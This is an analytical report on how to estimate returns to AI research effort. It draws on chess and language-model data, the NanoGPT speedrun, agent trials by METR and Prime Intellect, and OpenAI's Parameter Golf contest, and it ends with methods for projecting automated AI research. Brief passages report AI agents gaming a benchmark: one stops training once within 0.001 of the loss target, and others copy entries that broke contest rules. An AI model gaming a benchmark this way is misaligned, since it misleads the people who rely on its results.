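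The high value for SAT solvers has a weak basis. The study behind it found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues turned this into a doubling every two years by assuming that hardware followed Moore's law. Progress was much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others. The central estimate of λ for image recognition, 1.4, is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make A rise 2.6 times as fast, whereas earlier reviews of research in other fields found fairly strong diminishing returns to having more researchers work at once.

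Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four subjects because the chess data are best. That is sensible on grounds of data quality, but unlike language models, chess programs don't need more and more computing power to train. The r estimated from chess may therefore be less relevant to AI, even though it is better measured.

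### Researchers and computing power as joint inputs

The number of chess tests combines people's ideas with computer time. Douglas and Verstyuk instead tried to explain AI progress since the middle of the last century with researchers and computing power as separate inputs:

output = Z × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

Z stands for everything else that affects productivity. The output can be papers or patents published per year, the rating of chess programs, or performance on AI benchmarks. Computing power is the total stock of computers in the United States, calculated from yearly investment, operations per second per dollar, and depreciation. The exponents follow from the payroll share in research organisations.

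The formula gives a simple explanation for the slow growth in papers and patents. Computing power doubled about every two years, or half a doubling per year. Multiplying that by computing power's exponent, 0.2, gives a tenth of a doubling per year, so output should double every ten years, as papers and patents did. Growth in the number of researchers would make output grow faster. Because Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from payroll data, they fitted only the overall level of output, not its growth rate. The formula explained 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but only 66% to 79% for chess and the AI benchmarks.

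The benchmarks improved much faster than the formula predicts, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that they underestimated computing power for AI, because they assumed that AI always used the same share of all computers. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022, which suggests that the share rose a lot. The compute for individual AI models doubled about every six months in that period. If all computing power for AI had grown that fast, the formula would predict a doubling every 2.5 years, in line with the benchmarks, but it would also predict far too many papers.

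This work supports the idea that AI progress depends on both people and computers, but it does not estimate r. The formula has no β, so it assumes ideas never get harder to find, and most of its outputs are not measures of algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the number of published papers need not halve the compute needed to train a model, or change it at all.

### What r might be for language models

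Cunningham and colleagues use simple division for language models. They assume that A triples each year, following Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and that research effort also triples:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

But published estimates of the growth in A differ widely. METR's count of operations for GPT-2 implies about 1.6× a year, and Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10×. With the same growth in effort, these estimates give

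r = ln 1.6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.43

r = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

The growth of research effort is uncertain as well, so this table varies both:

| Yearly gain in A | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples | r if effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

r increases almost fivefold from the lowest to the highest gain in A, but only doubles from the fastest to the slowest growth in effort. Uncertainty about headcount matters even less. If people make up a third of research spending and experimental compute triples, r is 1 when staff triple and 1.14 when they only double. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on the measure of progress before the headcount estimate.

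The right measure depends on what the researchers were trying to improve. Frontier labs don't employ thousands of people to make a GPT-2-level model cheaper, so dividing that gain by the labs' total effort probably gives too low an r. Ho's 10× estimate covers more of what the labs do, but its range of 2× to 50× gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6.

The estimate of r also depends on the scale used to measure A. Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year corresponds to about 79 Elo points. If an analyst used the Elo rating as A, a gain of 79 points on a rating of 3,500 would be growth of only 2% a year. Simple division would then give an r of about 0.1 instead of 2.4, although the program's improvement was the same. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that should grow exponentially when effort does, which favours efficiency over the rating.

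Cunningham and colleagues also combine figures that don't quite match. Their estimate of growth in A comes from models published between 2012 and 2023 by universities as well as companies, while their main staff estimate covers frontier labs from 2023 to 2025. For experimental compute, they use the growth in the world's total stock of AI chips, about 3.3× a year, because labs don't publish how much of their compute goes to experiments. An r of 1 is a reasonable starting point, but it comes out at exactly 1 because they rounded several rough estimates to the same number.

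Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar calculation with data from OpenAI. They estimated these yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, for the period after it released ChatGPT in November 2022:

- 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, or about 3×
- 1.3 for spending on compute, or about 3.7×
- 0.85 for staff, or about 2.3×

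They gave compute a weight of 0.67 and staff the remaining 0.33:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

They considered weights for compute between 0.59 and 0.75, but r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 over that whole range.

Ho and Whitfill also repeated the older method, using the number of papers on language processing to measure effort, and got a central estimate of about 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The choice of effort measure can therefore change the estimate a lot after all, if the labs' own inputs are replaced with a measure of a different group of people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on the paper-based estimates, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. They treat these as preliminary evidence that r is above 1, the threshold that matters for self-sustaining acceleration.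 The estimate from OpenAI's inputs is slightly below 1.

All these values of r assume that every input grows together. Hiring alone raises A by much less. If r = 1 and people make up a third of research spending, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would eventually multiply A by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment, which lowers all their estimates to below 1. Even the adjusted estimates may be too optimistic, since they assume that researchers can always find useful work without more experiments.

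### Does the effort cause the gains?

Suppose larger training budgets made existing methods more effective, so that A would have tripled every year without any extra research, and investors also tripled the labs' research budgets every year. An analyst would calculate r = 1, even though the extra research contributed nothing to A. The language-model estimates have only an average growth rate for each series, so no statistical test can rule this out.

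Research probably has some effect, since we can trace many efficiency gains to particular experiments. But growing training compute probably accounts for part of the measured gain. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r are too high for a future in which compute grows slowly, because they come from a period when it grew rapidly. For example, if 1.7× of a threefold yearly gain comes from running transformers at a larger scale, r falls from 1 to about 0.5.

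Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite estimates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. With effort tripling, these estimates give r values of 0.37 and 0.83, respectively. Their paper also describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm only helps once there is enough training compute to use it. Research would then appear to have high returns while training runs kept growing, but improvements in A would stop raising capability soon after that growth stopped.

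Progress can also cause effort. When a method works, investors provide money and researchers change subjects to work on it. ChatGPT's success brought OpenAI a lot of money and many researchers, and the period that Ho and Whitfill studied begins with its release. If effort rises because progress is already fast, a statistical model will overestimate the effect of effort. It will underestimate the effect if managers add people to projects that are stuck, because large teams will then seem to achieve little.

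Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, meaning something that changes research effort but doesn't otherwise affect progress. A chip shortage forces a lab to run fewer experiments, but it may not qualify because it also limits the lab's training runs, which can affect measured efficiency directly. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess and found none that had enough data and was clearly more credible than assuming that progress did not affect effort. They concede that this problem could overturn their result.

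### Delays and missing inputs

Research takes time to affect a finished model, since a frontier training run alone can take three months or more. A constant delay doesn't distort the estimate of r while effort grows steadily, because last year's effort grew as fast as this year's, but it does when growth changes. Suppose the true r is 1, results take a year to appear, and effort has been tripling annually. If effort then grows sixfold in one year, A will still only triple that year, and the analyst will calculate an r of 0.61. The following year, effort triples again while A grows sixfold, and the analyst will calculate an r of 1.6.

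Cunningham and colleagues think steady growth is a fair assumption for the past, but don't expect it to hold if AI systems speed up research. OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown so fast that its research effort may already have stopped growing at a steady rate in 2026. Dividing one recent year's growth in A by the same year's growth in effort could therefore be badly misleading, even with perfect data.

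The Jones model also lets research speed up without limit. If λ = 1 and a lab had a million times as many researchers, A would immediately rise a million times as fast. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the model for economies where inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of A limits how much extra effort can achieve at any one time. Trammell's model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

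Estimates that use only a lab's own inputs leave out outside research that the lab didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Language models depend on them, but the idea owes a lot to work on image recognition. They think leaving out this work probably makes r too low, because the number of researchers and the supply of compute have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. For example, if A triples each year while a lab's own effort grows 3.8× and the combined effort behind its ideas only doubles, r is 0.82 when calculated from the lab's own effort and 1.6 when calculated from the combined effort.

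Ho and Whitfill also suggest that the correction could be smaller, because outside ideas may be less useful to frontier labs if nobody knows whether they work in very large models. Counting papers can also miss outside ideas, since a count of language-processing papers omits work on images.

### Efficiency in training and in use

Estimates of r for AI usually measure efficiency by how much compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers also try to make the finished model cheaper to run, which can conflict with reducing training compute. For example, a developer may train a small model on far more text than would be ideal for its size, because a small model costs less to run. A then falls by the usual measure, because the same performance took more training compute, even though the researchers achieved their goal.

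The published values of r mix several kinds of efficiency. In chess, A is the computer time a program needs to play at a given strength. For image recognition it is training compute, and for reinforcement learning it is the amount of practice a system needs. Epoch AI acknowledges that the last two don't exactly match its model of AI systems that do research, where A determines how much work they can do with a fixed number of chips. We therefore can't use an r of 1.4 for training image-recognition networks to calculate directly how many more AI researchers a lab could run after doubling its effort.

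Chan and colleagues agree that nobody knows how similar r is for training and for use. They argue that a proper estimate would include both, but say there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. They also note that most estimates omit improvements from post-training and better tools, and that including these would raise r. If labs have moved researchers from training methods to making models more efficient to use, the effort that went into training grew more slowly than the total, so dividing by the total would make r too low for training.

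### Experiments inside labs

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. A lab could randomly assign different compute budgets to teams and compare the improvements they find. Because the assignment is random, a team's success could not be the reason it got a larger budget. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, and suggest using AI agents to make such an experiment cheaper.

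The easiest method they propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The answer for doubling both would give an estimate of λ, because it concerns the immediate effect of more effort. If managers expected 1.5 times as much progress, λ would be about 0.58. With an r of 1 from the growth rates, β would also be about 0.58. Given these values, a lab that had been tripling both effort and efficiency every year and then suddenly doubled its effort could expect A to be about 44% higher after one year than it would otherwise have been.

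## A training contest where both effort and gains are recorded

Ho and Whitfill would like labs to run experiments that relate research effort to results. The NanoGPT speedrun already provides some of this information publicly, on a small scale. Contestants publish the code for every new record, so anyone can measure the gain from each change, and analysts can ask the contestants how long they worked on each one.

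### From 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds

Contestants train a small language model on one machine with eight H100 chips until its loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. In *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, Jordan asks for enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target, because results vary slightly from run to run. The rules restrict some compiler settings, but contestants can otherwise change the architecture, optimiser and code freely.

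Machines of the same type also differ slightly in speed, so a contestant first reruns the current record on their own machine. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant measured 86.74 seconds for the old code and 86.22 for the new. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time, giving a new record of 85.58 seconds.

| Date | Training time | Total speedup |
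|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 35× |

The June time comes from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which describes how the company's automated research system improved on a time of 79.7 seconds. Progress was faster in the first eight months, when the 15-fold gain was equivalent to 58× a year, than from January 2025 to June 2026, when the gain was about 1.8× a year.

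By April 2026, 38 people had set 82 records, and ten of them accounted for 90% of the speedup. One leading contestant, who describes the work in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, had a job outside AI and had been experimenting with language models in their free time for only six months. They contributed most of the changes that brought the record down from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and many of those changes had not appeared in any paper. An analyst who measured research effort by lab staff or published papers would not have counted this person's work.

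### The price of a 1% gain

In July 2026 METR estimated how much work had gone into the contest. It interviewed two prolific contestants, who had set 25 of the records between them, and asked for details about six:

| Record | Reduction in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
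| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 34, the contestant spent about 20 of the 25 hours looking for a hypothesis worth testing. Record 58 came from three days of work on some 30 ideas. Record 43 took much less effort because it needed only some tuning and a one-line change based on an existing paper.

METR then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours spent on every record from the code, the contestants' discussions and the timing logs. METR warned the model that a short piece of code can result from weeks of failed attempts. The model still estimated only about 90 hours for the six records that had taken 142, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. The corrected total is about 1,650 hours, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

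Before record 19, cutting the current training time by 1% cost about $200. From record 19 onwards, it took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. The earlier records made training about 14 times as fast for $50,000, while the later ones made it only 2.3 times as fast for about $200,000.

Within the later period, however, the work needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If β in the Jones model were 1, doubling the speed would have doubled the work needed for each 1%, say from 16 hours to 32. The steady amount of work implies that β was close to zero, so returns hardly fell. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The two contestants said their tools and intuition had improved but good ideas had become harder to find, and these effects may have cancelled out.

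The evidence for a β near zero is weak. The correction factor of 1.58 comes from only six records and has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours. An error that affects all records equally would not change β, but one that grew over time would. If the true work per 1% rose by half while the speed doubled, β would be about 0.58. The AI model could easily have missed such a rise, because it had little information about the failed work. It estimated about 7 hours for record 46, which had taken 40. In the interviews, the work per 1% fell from 20 hours for the three earlier records to 13 for the three later ones, but this is a very small sample.

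METR's total also leaves out a lot of work. One of the two contestants spent about 500 additional hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. If all of that time went into records after the nineteenth, those records would have taken about 22 hours per 1% instead of 16. The data also omit people who tried to set a record and failed.

METR ignored the cost of compute because the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Frontier labs spend more on research compute than on staff, so steady returns to labour in the speedrun don't imply that a lab could get the same returns by hiring alone.

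### Borrowed ideas and new ones

The early records were cheap largely because contestants could copy techniques that other people had already developed. In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records, with Claude's help, by the origin of the main idea:

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | A pattern of connections between layers from another type of network | 3.0× |
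| Invented in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to about 32×, which matches the 31× total apart from rounding. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. According to METR's July estimates, an imported change took about two hours of work per 1% gain, and an invented one took about eight times as much.

Contestants spent effort only on adopting the imported ideas, not on developing them. For record 12, they switched to FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch software library for computing attention efficiently, and got a 30% speedup. PyTorch's developers had already done the harder work of building it. Contestants also adopted rotary position embeddings early on, without repeating the original experiments.

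An analyst who leaves out this earlier research can get the wrong r. Suppose the contestants' first 330 hours or so of work were all the research behind record 19. The later work would then have increased total effort fivefold for a 2.3-fold gain, which gives an r of about 0.5. But the effort needed for a 1% gain should then have risen fivefold too, and METR found no rise. If 10,000 hours (an invented number) of outside research had also gone into record 19, the later work would have added only about 13% to the total, and r would be nearly 7. We can't tell from the speedrun which estimate is closer to the truth because nobody has counted the outside hours.

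METR also rated how original each change was. Shallow changes include updating a library or changing a single setting, while moderate ones adapt known methods in ways that require expertise. Together, they contributed roughly 21× of the 31× speedup. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5×, mostly through Muon's 1.35×. Competent engineering with known methods therefore produced most of the speedup. But the contest does not measure how useful an idea is elsewhere, and Muon, which several frontier-scale models now use, was probably far more useful outside the speedrun than in it.

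### Fewer operations or faster code

To find out how much of the speedup was a gain in algorithmic efficiency (A), Gundlach had AI models estimate how many tokens and operations each record required. Operations fell almost as much as training time, so everything else contributed a speedup of only about 1.1×.

The leading contestant's own list for autumn 2025 gives more weight to engineering. It contains rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes:

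- Ten machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds. One of them widens the stretch of text that the model can look back on in stages during training, which saved 4 seconds. Another gives each chip the beginnings of many documents instead of one long document, which saved 3.
- Six engineering changes saved about 9 seconds. Adopting FlashAttention 3 accounted for 3 of them, and loading data in the background for 1.5.

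Engineering therefore provided about a third of the listed savings. This is consistent with Gundlach's estimate of 1.1×, since cutting 9 seconds from a three-minute run is only a 1.05× gain. But the library update that made the speedrun 9% faster in 2024 would leave almost no room within that 1.1× for other engineering changes.

A likely explanation is that 1.1× is a net figure. As a training run gets shorter, tasks of fixed length, such as starting programs and loading data, take up a larger share of it, and the chips spend more of their time waiting. Engineers then have to improve the code just to keep utilisation from falling, as they do when a company builds a larger cluster. Gundlach's split is the right one for estimating A, but it probably understates what the engineers achieved.

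### What AI agents have contributed

By April 2026 the official history listed four records credited jointly to an AI system and a human. *Aster* (2026) compares the gains from the first three systems, which were 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster, which sped up the kernels. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were no deeper. Nobody has published how much computing these systems used or how many failed attempts preceded the records. Recursive later gained 2.8%, which would have taken a person about 44 hours at METR's rate.

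To compare costs directly, METR gave agents based on six models five days and up to $10,000 each, including compute, to improve on record 78. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code. Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

METR summarises such results by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same gain. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the human is. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

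| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By METR's central estimate, both models were better value than a human for small budgets. Over the full $10,000, however, Opus 4.8 cost about $6,700 per 1%, compared with $2,500 for a human. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to progress in the speedrun, though people working with agents might have achieved more.

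This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their costs include computing and the human costs don't. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks the agents ran many of them wastefully. If that range applies to Opus 4.8, the model itself cost $1,000 to $3,000, or about $700 to $2,000 per 1%. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup. Counting only those changes raises the cost to between $1,100 and $3,300 per 1%, about the same as for a human.

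The maintainer rejected changes that were tuned too closely to the target. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the 3.28 target. The maintainer described most of the agents' other work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads the training data. The model got the idea by studying how long each training step took.

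Agents can also remember solutions from their training data. In earlier tests, METR started agents from record 12, and Opus 4.7 proposed techniques that it recognised as later speedrun records. METR discarded those results. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after number 78.

### Longer runs and newer models

The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on a separate track of the contest, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps rather than the training time. They can change the optimiser and related settings but not the architecture. A method that needs fewer steps can still be slower if each step takes longer, so these results don't translate directly into savings in time or operations.

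In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They used 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $28,000 at $2 an hour. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents built heavily on methods that people submitted during the experiment. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the starting point. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude often stopped and waited for instructions, once for more than two hours.

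For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human submission needed 2,600:

| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to humans closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
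| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 made far more progress than GPT-5.5, one of the best models in METR's test. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, which was sometimes caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results and retried old ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which ordinary ablations would miss.

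These figures show each model's best run, not its typical one. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the large gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much more reliable than the small gaps between models ranked next to each other. Fable 5 took almost nine days to reach its result.

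None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. The agents had no internet access, but they may have learned about the published methods in training. Fable 5's result is therefore good evidence that a model can test and combine optimiser ideas by itself, but not that it could have come up with the ideas behind the human record. Testing and combining ideas is still valuable, because much of the human speedup also came from adapting and combining existing work.

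### A contest with a thousand entrants

OpenAI ran a similar contest with many more people. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 participants made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. They had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a model with the lowest possible loss, and the model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes. The cloud company Runpod provided $1 million of computing, or about $500 per submission.

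Parameter Golf provides much less information about returns to effort than the speedrun does. Nobody seems to have recorded how long the participants worked. The contest also fixed training time and rewarded lower loss, so an analyst would need a scaling law to convert the results into gains in A. Several of the best entries succeeded by compressing the weights after training, which makes a model smaller but does not reduce the compute needed to train it.

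The contest does show that agents can increase the number of entries much faster than the number of ideas. The vast majority of participants mentioned using coding agents, and many submissions made only small changes to the current top entries. This helped good ideas spread, but when an entry got a high score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days and had to build an AI system to select the ones its staff should check. Counting submissions would therefore greatly overstate the growth in useful research.

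Deciding which ideas are new is also hard. OpenAI praised one participant for creating two mechanisms, SmearGate and BigramHash, from scratch. These mechanisms closely resemble the speedrun's Smear Module, which mixes a little of the previous token into each token, and its Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. METR's categories of imported and invented ideas have the same weakness, because they depend on whether the person classifying a change knows about earlier versions.

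OpenAI also used the contest to find talented people. A contest can reveal ability that a CV would not, as the speedrun did with its leading contestant. However, contests favour people with a lot of free time.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Some speedrun ideas also work in larger models. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the recent improvements to nanochat, the project behind the $73 training run. He judges that model by its average performance on 22 tests, so the improvements do more than help it reach a particular loss.

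Gundlach compared the speedrun's main track with a second track for models with 350 million parameters and found similar gains. Most of the second track's progress came from a single submission that applied the main track's methods at the larger size. Training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters show gains only slightly smaller than at 124 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4 took more than 30,000 times as much.

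Other improvements depend on the small scale of the contest. Saving one second is a 1.3% gain in a 77.5-second run but makes no difference in a three-month run. In one case, changing the number of adjustable values that control connections in the network from 64 to 56 or 72 saved about 1.5 seconds, possibly because of how the values were divided among the eight chips. The change may not help on another machine, let alone in a frontier model.

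The speedrun also leaves out two likely sources of progress at the frontier. Its training text stays the same, so it can't measure gains from better data. It also doesn't reward methods that become useful only with much more compute, and Gundlach found no clear example of a strongly scale-dependent innovation among the records. The recent rate of 1.8× a year could therefore be higher than the speedrun's methods would achieve in a large model, but still lower than the total rate of algorithmic progress at frontier labs.

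## How to project progress when people, computing power and AI labour grow at different rates

Speedrun contestants needed little computing power for their experiments, so a forecast of their progress could almost ignore it. Frontier labs spend more on research compute than on staff, and AI systems now do part of the research. An analyst can build a projection for such a lab in four steps:

1. Project people, experimental compute and AI labour separately.
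2. Combine them into research effort, with an assumption about how easily one can replace another.
3. Convert effort into algorithmic efficiency (A) using the return to research effort, r, and allow for a delay.
4. Let better models add to AI labour, and check whether this feedback fades or keeps speeding up progress.

### When effort grows more slowly

Suppose r is 1, and effort and A have both been tripling every year. Investors then cut back, and effort grows only 1.5× a year. A will eventually grow 1.5× a year as well, but it takes time to slow down, because the lab still has the large research programme it built up during the boom. In the Jones model, the length of the delay depends on λ and β:

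| Year after the slowdown | Growth in A if λ and β are both 1 | Growth in A if both are 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4× | 2.7× |
| 2 | 1.9× | 2.4× |
| 3 | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| 5 | 1.6× | 1.9× |

Over the five years, A rises 19-fold in the first case and 52-fold in the second. A forecaster who assumed that annual growth slowed to 1.5× immediately would predict a 7.6-fold rise, and one who ignored the slowdown would predict a 243-fold rise. Both cases are worth reporting because past growth rates don't determine λ or β.

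The long-run rate also depends on r. With effort growing 1.5× a year, A would eventually grow about 1.2× a year if r is 0.43 and 2.3× if r is 2.1.

### Ten times the people with the same computers

This projection treats effort as a single quantity. If people and experimental compute grow at different rates, the analyst has to decide how far one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights for the two inputs, it is

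research effort = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is research labour and E is experimental compute, each relative to its starting level. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(L × E). This table holds experimental compute fixed:

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |

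The choice of σ matters little for a lab that doubles its staff, but a great deal for one that could run a thousand AI researchers for every human one. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and adding labour without adding compute can raise effort only up to a ceiling. That ceiling is 2× the current level with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, and 1.5× if compute gets two-thirds of the weight, which is closer to how labs divide their spending.

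The value of σ also matters more over time. Suppose labour grows tenfold a year and experimental compute doubles each year. In the first year, effort grows 3.3×, 4.5× or 5.2× for σ = 0.5, 1 or 2. In the fifth year alone, it grows 2.0×, 4.5× or 9.6×. By then, effort grows as fast as compute, the slower input, if σ = 0.5, and nearly as fast as labour if σ = 2. An elasticity that fits a few years of past data well can therefore give a very poor ten-year forecast.

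### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, σ is the strength of that response:

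ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, ten times as many people with the same compute would give 4.6 times the effort.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because an experiment that used little compute in 2016 might be too small to be informative about a 2024 model. This version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra people achieve nothing without more experiments.

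The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price trends. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can replace people with computers. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which is how buyers behave when something they can't do without gets more expensive.

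The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year. The estimates would be distorted if that ratio changed over time, but not if it were constant at some other value. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. If σ were zero, a cost-conscious company would add staff only as fast as its number of experiments grew, yet staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year. The second estimate is therefore hard to accept literally, even on its own data.

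The first estimate is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks gave similar results, but when they changed how they calculated compute prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements (below 1). Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. A forecaster can reasonably try values from 0.5 to 2, and should distrust any conclusion that depends on one particular value.

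### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Much of the disagreement is about whether useful experiments must get bigger as frontier models do. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that if experiments must grow in full proportion to frontier models, better software alone could not set off an explosive acceleration. Scale-dependent innovations are one reason to think experiments must grow. Greater efficiency doesn't relax this limit by itself. It lets experiments use less compute, but it also makes the next frontier model more powerful for the same compute, so the gap between experiments and frontier models stays the same.

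One reply is that researchers can learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a lab that has to test ideas at a hundredth of the scale of its final run finds a way to get equally reliable answers at a thousandth, it can run ten times as many experiments with the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve these methods. AI labour might help by designing experiments more carefully and stopping hopeless ones earlier.

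Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, allows a rough test of Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training runs grew fivefold, so the typical experiment shrank by about half each year relative to a frontier run. This falls between Whitfill and Wu's first version, which assumes that the size of frontier models doesn't matter, and their second, which assumes that experiments stay the same size relative to frontier runs.

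A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations. Many of these carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so developers can check the results without training a whole model. The hardware used to develop the innovations grew 2.1-fold a year. On that trend, the median project would use about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which would be a large cluster for a university but a small one for a frontier lab. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight.

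That conclusion may be too optimistic because the catalogue leaves out failed experiments and the resources they used. A lab may test fifty ideas to find one that works.

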